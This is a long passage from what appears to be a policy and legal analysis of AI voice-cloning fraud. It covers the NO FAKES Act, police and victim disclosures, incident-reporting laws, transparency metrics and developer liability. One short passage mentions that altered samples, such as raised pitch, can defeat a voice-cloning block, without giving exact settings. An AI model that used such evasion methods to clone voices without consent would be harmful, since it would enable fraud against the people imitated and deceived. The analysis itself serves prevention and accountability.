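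The sponsors answer that they added the counter-notice to protect speech, but it is a weak remedy for a wrongly removed clip. The person who posted the clip must sign before a notary, give an address and agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. If the platform decides to restore the clip, it sends a copy of the counter-notice to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist has to reveal their identity to the person they mocked. The platform may also refuse to restore the clip, and the wait of at least 14 days could easily outlast an election campaign.

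The penalty for false complaints is stronger. A complainant who knowingly misrepresents the facts owes at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. Inserra points out that penalties in American copyright law haven't prevented abuse of a similar system, where study estimates of the share of improper notices range from 5% to 70%. Copyright law has no comparable minimum penalty, so the bill might deter more people, but only if the victims of false notices can afford to sue.

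Another problem is that a clerk would issue the subpoena once the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the complaint had merit. That could expose a whistleblower who used a synthetic voice. Congress could fix much of this by requiring a judge's approval for subpoenas, protecting reasonable judgements about satire and news, and giving platforms a deadline for restoring disputed clips. None of these changes would make it harder to remove an obvious fraud.

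Roll Call reports that the trade group NetChoice opposes the bill because it would encourage platforms to remove lawful content, while YouTube and TikTok support it. So does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which gathered more than 16,000 signatures. Senators Mike Lee and Alex Padilla let the bill out of committee but wanted further changes.

#### Status in December 2026

The NO FAKES Act isn't law. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the law firm Manatt judged the bill closer to enactment than in any earlier session. The record industry's trade association, the RIAA, lists a companion House bill, H.R. 8915, in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*. The unanimous action was by a Senate committee, and the full Senate has been harder to persuade.

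On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He asked whether it could apply to AI images like those President Trump shares, or to satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn replied that it targeted online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons cited the bill's hearings and committee work and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", but that doesn't answer Cruz's question. Another objection followed on 17 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

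### Live calls and private messages

Blackburn's argument about scams is only partly right. The bill would help with a fake celebrity advertisement for an investment scheme, because scammers have to post it publicly. It would probably not cover a cloned voice in a call to one bank employee, because it concerns replicas made available to the public, and its matching duty applies only to "publicly available" copies. A platform would also have nothing to remove once the call ends.

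Help has to come from the phone company or messaging app that connected the call, and from the bank. A victim who has a voicemail or recorded voice note should keep it, because it may be the only copy anyone can trace.

Copies are harder to remove from private messages because a recording can spread without ever being public. In an end-to-end encrypted app such as WhatsApp, only the people in the conversation can read the messages, so the company can't search everyone's chats for a fingerprint and depends on recipients to report the message. A school or family can also forward the developer's letter to the group where the fake is circulating.

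Mass calls offer a better chance of catching a fake, because the calling firm needs the recording before it starts dialling. Voice Broadcasting had the fake Biden message before it placed 9,581 calls. A calling firm could check each customer's audio for a watermark or compare it with fingerprints from voice developers, and ask for proof of permission when it finds a match. The customer's file may be close to the original, so a detector is much more likely to work on it than on a voter's recording of the call.

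## Giving evidence and telling victims, authorities and the public

Police can do little unless they know who made a fake, but a platform can remove it without that information. The person imitated usually needs proof that they never said the words, and a regulator wants to know whether the same thing could happen again. A developer can meet most of these needs and still protect its customers' privacy if it gives each of them only the information they need.

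| Audience | What it needs | When | What the developer can usually disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and courts | The customer's identity, payments, logins, voice sample and script | Save the records at once and hand them over when a valid order arrives | What the order specifies, or more in an emergency |
| Victims | Confirmation that the recording is fake, with a reference number for the bank and police | Within a day, or within the hour if a payment or vote is close | That its system made the recording, and when, but not who the customer is |
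| Regulators | What went wrong, how many people it affected and how the developer has responded | By the legal deadline, where there is one | An account of the case without victims' private details |
| Other companies and the public | Warning signs, and figures that show whether the safeguards work | Warning signs at once, the full account after the fix | Methods and totals that identify nobody |

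### Police and courts

In the United States, police can ask a company to preserve an account's data while they apply for a court order. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) agrees to hold the data for up to 90 days and to extend that by another 90. It warns that it may not keep the records otherwise. A victim may need weeks to find an officer who will take the case, so the developer should preserve the data without waiting for a police request.

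Police need legal process to see the data. OpenAI requires at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for content. In a voice-cloning case, the customer's name, card and login times would be account details, while the script, voice sample and finished audio would probably count as content. Anthropic also requires valid legal process and may reject requests that are too broad or vague.

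OpenAI requires a request to contain enough information to identify the account beyond doubt, but police investigating a fake call usually have a recording and don't know which account made it. A developer can solve this by searching for the recording first and giving the officer a reference number to cite in the order.

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies that carry or store the public's messages can voluntarily disclose to the government. It isn't clear that the Act covers a service that generates speech, but a cautious developer will assume it might. The Act allows disclosure in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, and OpenAI and Anthropic apply much the same test. Under that test, a detective trying to stop a grandmother from handing over $20,000 couldn't get the caller's name without an order, because only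 her money is in danger. ElevenLabs's test, "a serious risk of offline harm", is broad enough to include theft, but if the Act applies, ElevenLabs can't disclose more than the Act allows.

The Act is less strict about disclosures to private recipients, and lets a company give a bank the customer's name, but not the script, without an order. In Europe, the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, but a disclosure to a bank needs its own justification. Under both laws, the developer can pause the voice and urge the victim to call the bank without disclosing anything about the customer.

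Police should also ask whether the company will tell the suspect about the request. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law prohibits notice or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. Notice gives innocent customers a chance to challenge the request, but it could also give a fraudster time to move the money. An officer who needs secrecy should get a court order that forbids the notice.

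#### Requests from abroad

If the Fideuram callers had used an American service, the Milan investigators would have faced a slower process. OpenAI, for example, sometimes accepts foreign orders directly, but otherwise investigators must use treaty channels between governments. These often take many months, so a 180-day hold could expire before the paperwork arrived. OpenAI's European users have contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which generally requires an order under Irish law.

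The EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, should shorten this. It lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours if someone's life or safety is in danger. The regulation covers services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of them, so a company that generates speech could argue that it isn't covered.

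ElevenLabs' legal representative under the EU's Digital Services Act is a Polish subsidiary. European police can use a form to send that subsidiary non-emergency requests, according to a clause quoted in *EU DSA Single Point of Contact Designated* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

### Reporting a customer to the police

A developer may discover a fraud before any victim reports it, and ElevenLabs has published differing statements about what it will do in that case. Its safety page, as it stood in late November 2026, says "We refer criminal and other illegal activity to law enforcement." Its usage policy, updated on 9 October, says only that the company "may" report information if a case meets its offline-harm test. Its Digital Services Act page mentions notifying authorities only where the law requires it.

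On its own pages, ElevenLabs still promises referral to law enforcement. A victim who relied on the safety page would expect a referral, but the usage policy leaves the company free to decide against one. ConductAtlas' *Content Safety Review and Account Enforcement* (2026) suggests that ElevenLabs weakened its position in May. The tracker's entry for 21 May reports that the company's safety policy no longer mentioned referral to law enforcement, only "further action as appropriate". The same record lists zero changes to the clause and labels it stable, so it is poor evidence by itself and weaker than the company's own pages.

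No general law in the United States or Europe requires a developer to report voice fraud. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which leaves out most thefts. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material, and a firm duty like this can produce many reports. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 that the company made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of them because a file matched the hash of a known image. The paper gives no figure for fraud referrals.

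The duty to report abuse images would be hard to extend to fraud, because a scam script, unlike an abuse image, can have an innocent use. The number of reports is another obstacle. In the earlier example of a service that generates 2 million clips a day, reviewers received 72 fraudulent clips a day, or about 26,000 a year. If the service reported each one separately, it would send the police more reports in a year than the 22,364 AI-related complaints the FBI received nationwide in 2025. One report for each scheme, listing all its accounts, payments and targets, would be far more useful.

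An OpenAI case involving violent threats shows the risk of banning a customer without telling anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company had considered referring the case to the police but saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from its vice president O'Leary (2026) to a Canadian minister. After the attack, it discovered that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, according to DW.

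O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so it can refer an account even if the user has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

The criteria don't apply to fraud, since they concern physical violence. But a banned fraudster can likewise open a second account or move to another company, and only the police can compel a bank or phone company to identify them. A voice developer may also have firmer evidence than OpenAI had, because a clone of a stranger's voice asking a named person for bail money is hard to explain innocently, while an angry conversation may never lead to anything.

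A developer could reasonably refer a customer to the police when it has enough evidence for a ban and there is also a known loss, an attempt to mislead voters, or more than one target. It should first check whether the law allows it to include the script and the customer's name in the referral. If not, it can tell the police that it has preserved relevant records and that they should apply for an order to obtain them.

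### What the phone system does faster

American phone companies can already trace an illegal call to its source quickly, through a process called traceback. An industry group run by the trade association USTelecom asks the carrier that delivered the call to check its records and name the company that passed the call on. The group then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the carrier whose customer placed the call. FCC rules give each carrier 24 hours to answer, starting the next working morning if the request arrives outside business hours.

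Carriers have a strong reason to cooperate because the FCC can remove a provider from one of its databases, and carriers must refuse traffic from any provider that isn't listed there. Removal is a serious threat to a company whose whole business is passing on calls.

A similar system for voice developers could work like this:

1. A police force, bank or election office sends the recording, its wording and the time of the call to a shared contact point.
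2. Each developer in the scheme searches its records within 24 hours, including at weekends.
3. It answers "match", "no match" or "cannot tell", and preserves the records if there is a match.
4. The police apply for a court order for the customer's identity, citing the developer's reference number.

This would save detectives from guessing which company to contact. In the Biden case, investigators could have sent ElevenLabs a request on the Monday morning without waiting for Pindrop's analysis.

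When a phone call is traced, each carrier's records show which company to ask next. A recording has no such trail, so the contact point would have to ask every developer at once, which increases the risk of a false match. If 50 developers search and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Staff would therefore have to listen to every match before reporting it.

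The scheme would also fail for open-weight models, and a cloning site abroad could ignore the request. No other company currently has to cut off such a site, whereas phone carriers must cut off a provider that the FCC has removed from its database. App stores and card companies could take on that role.

Privacy is a harder problem for a voice search than for a phone traceback, because the search involves looking through what customers wrote, while a traceback discloses who passed on a call. A government could submit a satirist's recording and learn which company to pursue for the satirist's name. The scheme should therefore accept requests only from approved bodies and only in cases of fraud or deception about voting, and it should publish how many requests each body makes. Phone traceback doesn't help with calls through WhatsApp, so a developer scheme would be most valuable in cases like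 Fideuram's, if somebody had recorded the call.

### The person imitated and the person deceived

An impersonation usually harms both the person whose voice or face the fraudster copied and the person who believed the fake. The person copied may have to deal with angry relatives, voters or employers. The two victims need different help, but both benefit when the developer confirms that its system made the recording.

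A developer's confirmation that a recording is fake is most valuable when people don't believe the victim's denial. In January 2024, a recording spread that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, a high school principal in Maryland, making racist remarks. He received threats and went on leave. Baltimore County police didn't announce that the recording was fake until late April, when they charged the school's athletic director. If the developer had found the recording in its records, it could have cleared Eiswert within days.

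A developer should confirm that its system generated a recording because it can do so with little effort, and often nobody else can do so with the same certainty. It may fear that an admission will help someone sue it, but it can word the letter carefully rather than leave an innocent person under suspicion. The more serious risk is that the developer might be wrong, so it should first meet the standard of proof described earlier for telling a victim privately. It should also check the whole recording, because if someone has spliced two generated sentences into a real speech, a letter calling the recording "synthetic" would help the speaker disown words they did say. The letter should include the recording's length and opening words, when the system generated it, and how the developer knows.

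A victim who wants the customer's name usually has to go to court. OpenAI's procedure for civil subpoenas is to notify the user before disclosing anything, where the law allows. The subpoena in the proposed NO FAKES Act would mostly apply to platforms. In Europe, people can ask any company responsible for their personal data for a copy of it and for any available information about its source. Someone whose voice a fraudster uploaded could try to use this right to get the sample. The developer would probably still withhold the customer's name to protect the customer's rights, and it might argue that the customer, rather than the developer, is responsible for the sample.

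#### Telling people who haven't complained

Senators Hassan and Josh Hawley wrote to AI companies in December 2025. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2025), they asked Anthropic and Google what they do to alert the police and the people or organisations impersonated or targeted by a fraudster, and to explain why if they do nothing. In 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further by urging companies to look for impersonations made with their products and notify victims quickly, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*.

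A developer can easily notify an impersonated senator, whose office has a public phone number. If the voice belongs to a private person, the developer may have only a sample labelled "Tom" and a script addressed to "Grandma". To find Tom, the developer would have to search the sample and the internet for clues about him, and he might resent that intrusion even if it helped. The developer should notify people when the account or script already identifies them, and otherwise pass what it has to the police.

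A message saying "someone has cloned your voice, click here" looks like a scam, so the developer should include no link, ask for no money or documents, and invite the recipient to look up the company's number themselves. It could also contact a public figure's office or an employer's security team. If the fraudster is still active and police are investigating, the developer should ask the police whether a warning would interfere, but it shouldn't wait if someone is about to pay.

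The people deceived are harder to reach, because the developer knows what the fake said but rarely who heard or saw it. In New Hampshire, ElevenLabs could have confirmed to the attorney general that the recording was fake, and the attorney general could then have asked the firm that placed the calls to phone the same voters with a correction before the polls opened on Tuesday. For a fake posted online, the platform can show a correction to people who watched it. A general press release may not reach the people deceived, and it can introduce the false claim to people who hadn't heard it.

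### Regulators and incident-reporting laws

Several new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but most ordinary impersonations fall outside them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Does it cover an ordinary voice fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" linked to catastrophic harm, injury or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
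| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Similar incidents | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general models | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health or property | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems; without undue delay for general models | Usually not |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Services that generate or alter voices, faces and other media | Illegal or harmful content and false information | Promptly | Yes |

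California's law applies to very large models, so a company that makes only speech models may never reach the threshold. OpenAI and Google do reach it, but the harm must also be extreme. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Theft by false pretences counts only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. The alleged New York ring stole about an eighth of $1 billion over two years, and people made the decisions. A fully automated phone fraud that took more than $1 billion could qualify.

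The European law depends more on the product's intended use. A system built to influence how people vote counts as high-risk, but a general voice-cloning tool doesn't become high-risk when a customer misuses it. For the most powerful general models, a lawyer could argue that the €95 million loss is serious harm to property. That argument would be weak for most family frauds, and many voice models aren't powerful enough to fall under the rule.

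China's rules cover impersonation most directly. Since January 2023, a provider that finds illegal or harmful synthetic content must act against it, keep records and report promptly to the authorities. If users spread false information, the provider must also take steps to refute it. These rules would clearly cover an impersonation of an executive, but they might also cover a satirical clip that officials consider false, and the company would then be reporting a critic to the state. Democracies could adopt a similar duty but limit it to fraud and false voting instructions, rather than false information in general.

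Tech Policy Press (2026) describes a draft US federal bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Because it focuses on the largest developers, the bill would again leave out many voice specialists. A rule based on what the product does would work better for voice fraud. A developer could individually report cases involving, for example, a loss above $1 million, more than 100 targets or an election, and give quarterly totals for the rest. These criteria would have covered the Biden call and probably Fideuram's loss, if a developer had known its tool was involved in that loss.

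In Marketplace's *Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams* (2026), Hassan says that at least eight agencies have some authority over scams and don't coordinate well. A developer that reports to one of them can't assume the others will hear about it. Hassan describes a bill with Senator Rick Scott that would centralise the reporting of scams to the federal government, which could give developers a better place to send such reports.

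### Case reports and incident databases

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports about people who have misused their models, typically describing what a group was trying to do, how it used the model and what the company did about it. OpenAI has written about scam operations in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Google's January 2025 report concentrated on state-backed groups, which mostly used its Gemini model for research, coding and translation. Anthropic's August 2025 report included a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI help with romance scams.

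These reports give banks and other AI companies something specific to look for. Security teams can also exchange account names, web addresses and payment details privately. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and a few successful investigations don't show how many frauds it missed. Most of the published cases also involve text. Voice-cloning companies don't appear to have an established practice of publishing similar reports, even though their tools are more relevant to the calls that victims receive.

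Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and, separately, reports on individual threats. Its page of totals has no category for fraud or impersonation, so someone reading about one such case can't tell how many similar cases there were.

Incident databases collect cases involving many companies, mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, reproduces O'Leary's letter about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. For impersonations, they often have to list the developer as unknown, as anyone compiling an entry on Fideuram would. A developer could fill that gap by confirming its role once the police agree. Otherwise the databases will over-represent famous victims and the few companies whose tools have been identified.

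### The 2024 election accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, less than a month after the Biden call, 20 technology companies, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The signatories made eight broad commitments, including to develop detection and provenance tools, share what they learned and be open with the public about their policies. They set no numerical targets and appointed nobody to check compliance.

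Warner asked the signatories for specifics that May and pressed them to take "concrete measures", according to Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, assessed the results in February 2025. It found that the major companies had publicly adopted various measures against deepfakes, but that their policies were often vague, uneven and hard to evaluate, according to Biometric Update's summary. The accord's design deserves the same criticism, because it included no measure that outsiders could use to judge compliance.

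Warner tried again before the 2026 midterm elections, with letters to ElevenLabs, Synthesia, OpenAI, Google and many others. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) announced them on 16 March. Some of his requests are more practical than the accord. He asks developers to set up rapid-response channels through which verified news and civil society organisations can use their detection tools. He also asks for clear ways for victims to report impersonation, perhaps with separate tools for public figures and especially vulnerable groups, and wants limits on what resellers can do.

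A rapid-response channel would have helped in New Hampshire, where reporters got a score of 2% from the public classifier and had nobody to ask what it meant. The channel needs staff who can check the company's records, because faster access to the same classifier would still have given reporters the wrong result. The letters set no response time for the channels and can't compel anyone to create them.

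### Numbers a developer could publish

Hassan's April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee, is more useful for checking a company's performance because many of its questions require a count or a percentage as an answer.

| Hassan's question | What a developer could publish | ElevenLabs's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many users has the company banned for scams? | Fraud bans, appeals and reversals | No figure |
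| When does it report users to the police? | Number of referrals and of court orders received | A general promise to refer crimes |
| How many attempts to clone a voice without consent has it detected? | Attempts and unique users, before and after the clone existed | No figure |
| How well does the No Go block work? | Success rate in tests, with the number of tests | No figure |
| Do the police get more information from its marks and detectors than the public? | What each can learn, with error rates on phone audio | A public detector, but no description of extra police access |

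ElevenLabs's April statement to Axios included no figures. Six months later, ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) covered the scam report in which Hassan and Representative Don Beyer found that government partnerships with the private sector were still fragmented and voluntary. The article mentions no answers from voice companies. Hassan told Marketplace in November that the private sector had "a spotty record" on scams, and gave more credit to banks than to social media companies.

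Some of these numbers could be misleading even if accurate. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts to clone listed voices. The block stops 9,000, and staff later discover 200 of the 1,000 clones that got through.

- Rate the company can calculate from its records: 9,000 ÷ 9,200 ≈ 98%
- True rate: 9,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90%

If a company publishes the share of cloning attempts it blocked, that figure will look better when it fails to find the clones that got through. It can avoid this by having outside testers try to clone listed voices, say 500 times, with added noise and altered pitch, and publishing how many attempts the block stopped. It is also important to count users as well as attempts, since one fan could account for 300 blocked uploads of the same singer.

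In their December letters, Hassan and Hawley also ask for yearly counts of violations, split between those the company's own tools found and those it learned about from users or other outsiders. This split would be worth adopting. If nearly all confirmed frauds come from outside reports, the company's monitoring isn't working well, however many accounts it bans.

The Digital Services Act provides a partial template for public reporting. Companies that count as hosts must publish the number of notices they receive and the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. ElevenLabs says it publishes the reports the Act requires. These figures are too broad to show how well a company handles impersonation, so a voice developer would need to report fraud and political fakes separately from copyright complaints and offensive language.

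### What to keep back

Publishing more could expose customers and victims. An entry such as "One clone of a school principal in Maryland, March" effectively identifies the principal. A small developer can combine categories or report ranges, such as "fewer than ten", and leave out details that would identify a private victim. It should ask victims before publishing their cases, even under a false name, because neighbours may recognise the story.

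Publishing details of the misuse could also teach other fraudsters. If a customer got past the No Go list by raising a voice's pitch by a certain amount, publishing that amount would help others do the same. The developer can say publicly that altered samples defeated the block, give the exact setting to other developers in private, and publish a fuller account once the fix works. Banks need to know the fraudster's story and payment method immediately, and sharing those details doesn't reveal how to defeat the block.

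Secrecy also does harm, because it hides weak safeguards from customers and lawmakers as well as from criminals. Fraudsters can test a filter themselves for a few dollars, so they often know its weaknesses before the public does. Publishing the filter's overall success rate would give them little help, but it would let a senator, a journalist or a bank compare companies.

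## Liability when a developer does too little

Many of the steps described so far are voluntary, and a developer that skips them may lose only goodwill. Whether it also owes damages depends largely on what it knew and when. A hypothetical case makes the possible claims easier to compare.

A fraudster copies the voice of a Nashville roofer from a radio advertisement and leaves voicemails asking the roofer's customers to send their deposits to a new bank account. On Monday a customer who has lost $8,000 sends the recording to the developer of the voice tool. An employee finds the matching request in the company's records that afternoon, but nobody closes the fraudster's account with the company. On Wednesday the fraudster uses that account to make another message, and on Thursday a second customer hears the message and pays $20,000.

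Almost every claim depends on the Wednesday recording. If the fraudster had made both messages on Sunday, closing the account on Monday wouldn't have protected the second customer. The developer could then have helped only by warning her, assuming the script it had on file gave her name.

| Route | Who can bring it | What Monday's report changes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The developer knows what its customer is doing | The FTC may have other priorities, and refunds are hard to win |
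| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The roofer | The developer knows he didn't agree to the clone | The clause on tools covers only certain products |
| Negligence | The second customer | Her loss becomes easy to foresee | Many courts reject claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | The second customer | Very little | Financial loss again, and doubt about whether a service is a product |
| Aiding a fraud | The second customer | The developer has actual knowledge | Leaving an account open may not count as substantial help |

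### What became of the FTC's proposal

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or a government body. The fraudster broke it by pretending to call from the roofing company. The rule wouldn't have covered a caller posing as a grandson, because it doesn't forbid impersonating private individuals.

The FTC tried to fill that gap in March 2024 with a proposed rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. It would have banned the impersonation of individuals and made suppliers liable if they provided goods or services knowing, or with reason to know, that someone would use them for an unlawful impersonation. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* that the supplier provision could apply to generative AI companies. That provision closely fits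 the Nashville case, because the developer knew from Monday afternoon what its customer was doing.

In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed "at this time" with the part on suppliers (Federal Register, 2024). It gave no reason beyond further consideration, but its notice lists the objections. Three trade groups questioned whether companies would have to police misuse of their products and what that would cost, and feared that the proposal would discourage useful new tools. The think tank TechFreedom disputed the "reason to know" standard and asked whether the rule would apply to AI tools protected by Section 230, a law discussed below. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the software trade group SIIA opposed liability for suppliers but supported the ban on impersonating individuals.

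That ban doesn't appear to have become final either, although the FTC still listed the rule among its current rulemakings for 2026. On 24 September 2026 the agency asked for comments on a different extension, aimed at online platforms whose advertising systems may spread impersonation scams, not at developers of voice tools. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's criticism that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

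### What the FTC can still do

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and courts have long applied it to companies that give others the means to deceive. The clearest recent guide to the FTC's view is its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 Rytr agreed in a settlement to stop offering review-writing. The FTC cancelled the settlement in December 2025, finding in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint hadn't described a violation. The order quotes Chairman Andrew Ferguson's earlier objection that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

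But the order still accepts that a supplier can be liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that its customer will use the product to break Section 5. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew those users were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

Before Monday, the voice developer was in much the same position as Rytr. By Monday evening it had a victim's account, a recording and a matching request, and it kept serving the customer. The FTC could bring a case on those facts without contradicting its own order. But the order isn't a court ruling, and other commissioners could read the law differently. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* notes that the agency, which normally has five members, had only two at the time.

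The second customer can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. The agency might also struggle to get her money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get refunds in federal court, and the remaining ways are easier when a company has broken a specific rule. Breaking a rule can also bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The abandoned proposal would mainly have added those remedies, since the FTC said the proposal wouldn't change what was legal.

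The FTC could also look at the developer's promises. If the developer states on its website that it suspends accounts used for fraud but routinely leaves them open, that statement is deceptive. One mishandled report would hardly prove that the failure is routine, but 50 similar ones might.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and appearance. According to *The Deepfake Playbook for Counsel* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026), the Act also creates liability for technologies whose "primary purpose or function" is producing someone's voice without authorisation.

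Like the tools clause in the proposed NO FAKES Act, that definition probably covers an app selling unauthorised clones of country singers but not a general cloning service.

The roofer could argue that the relevant technology is the stored clone of his voice, not the whole service. The clone only produces his voice, and from Monday the developer knew that he hadn't agreed to it. This reading would give him a remedy, but unless the law also required the developer to know about the lack of consent, it would make a developer liable whenever a customer lied about it. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

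Even if the roofer won, the second customer would not recover her $20,000 through that lawsuit, because the Act protects the person whose voice was copied. The roofer's own losses would be things like cancelled jobs.

Courts may soon interpret the Act further. Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, describes one of the first major cases, which began in November 2026. Presley's company accuses Suno, an AI music generator, of cloning the singer's voice and training on his songs. It is easier to hold a company liable for copying a voice itself than for a customer's copying, so a win for Presley's company might not help the roofer much.

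### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed American ruling on voice clones also concerns a company's own copying. In 2019 and 2020, people who turned out to work for Lovo hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance site Fiverr, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). The actors say Lovo used their recordings to make clones, which it sold to subscribers under invented names.

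In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Lovo asked the court to dismiss all 16 claims. On 10 July 2025, Judge Oetken dismissed some and let others continue.

- **New York's right of publicity: continues.** State law forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The judge found that it suited the dispute better than copyright or trademark law.
- **Contract: continues.** The actors say their Fiverr messages limited how the buyers could use the recordings. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that such messages could plausibly form an enforceable contract.
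- **Consumer protection: continues.** New York law also prohibits deceptive business practices, as The Fashion Law's *A Case Over AI Voice Clones Poses First-of-Its-Kind Questions* reports.
- **Trademark: dismissed.** Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from, and the actors' voices didn't do that.
- **Copyright: mostly dismissed.** Copyright protects a particular recording, not the qualities of a voice, so a new recording that merely sounds like the actor doesn't infringe it. The judge allowed the actors to rewrite their claim about AI training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

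At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Lovo did what they allege.

The Nashville roofer would find it harder to bring the claims that survived. He has no contract with the developer. He could argue under a law like New York's that the developer used his voice for trade by charging for a service that produced it. The developer would reply that its customer chose the voice and lied about having permission. That defense would be weaker for Wednesday than for Sunday, because by Wednesday the developer knew about the lie.

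### Other lawsuits, and the missing one

Most of the other voice cases are also about what companies did with people's recordings. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that the two companies have asked judges to dismiss claims by book narrators. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) covers similar allegations against nine companies. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the musician and others have proposed a class action against Suno.

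A case about images is closer to the invented one because it concerns what users made. The plaintiffs say people used tools from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Stability AI to create sexually explicit images of them as children. Huo (2026) reports in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* that more plaintiffs joined in July 2026. If the suit succeeds, it will show that a developer can be liable for its users' crimes. But a voice company could still point to the many lawful uses of its product.

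No fraud victim appears to have sued the cloning service that a fraudster used, at least not in a case reported in the news by early December 2026. The most likely reason is that victims rarely know which service it was. Finding out may require suing an unnamed defendant and then issuing a subpoena, which could easily cost more than the $20,000 at stake, though a loss the size of Fideuram's would justify the expense.

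### Negligence and the criminal in the middle

To win a negligence claim, the second customer must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates.

Lack of care is the easiest part of a negligence claim to prove. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose pausing an account takes $40 of staff time, with a 5% chance that the customer is innocent and loses $500 of work, while an active fraudster has a 30% chance of taking another $20,000 that week. Pausing would cost $65 on average and could prevent an average loss of more than $5,000, so it would be reasonable under Hand's test.

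- Cost of pausing the account: $40 + (5% × $500) = $65
- Expected loss from leaving it open: 30% × $20,000 = $6,000

Pausing the account would be sensible even if the estimates were badly wrong. Common practice can also count as evidence of reasonable care. In *Is This Real?* (2026), the law firm Wiley suggests that companies consider procedures for responding to claims about unauthorised synthetic media. As more companies adopt such procedures, a developer without any will look more careless.

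Duty is harder to establish. American courts don't usually hold one person responsible for another's crimes without a special relationship, such as a hotel's with its guests. The developer will say that it had never heard of the second customer and that the fraudster's decision to steal relieves it of responsibility.

The victim has a good answer to the second point. Under a widely followed principle, a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Before Monday's report, the developer could foresee only that some customers misuse voice tools, but afterward it could foresee that this customer would use this voice to deceive more of the roofer's customers.

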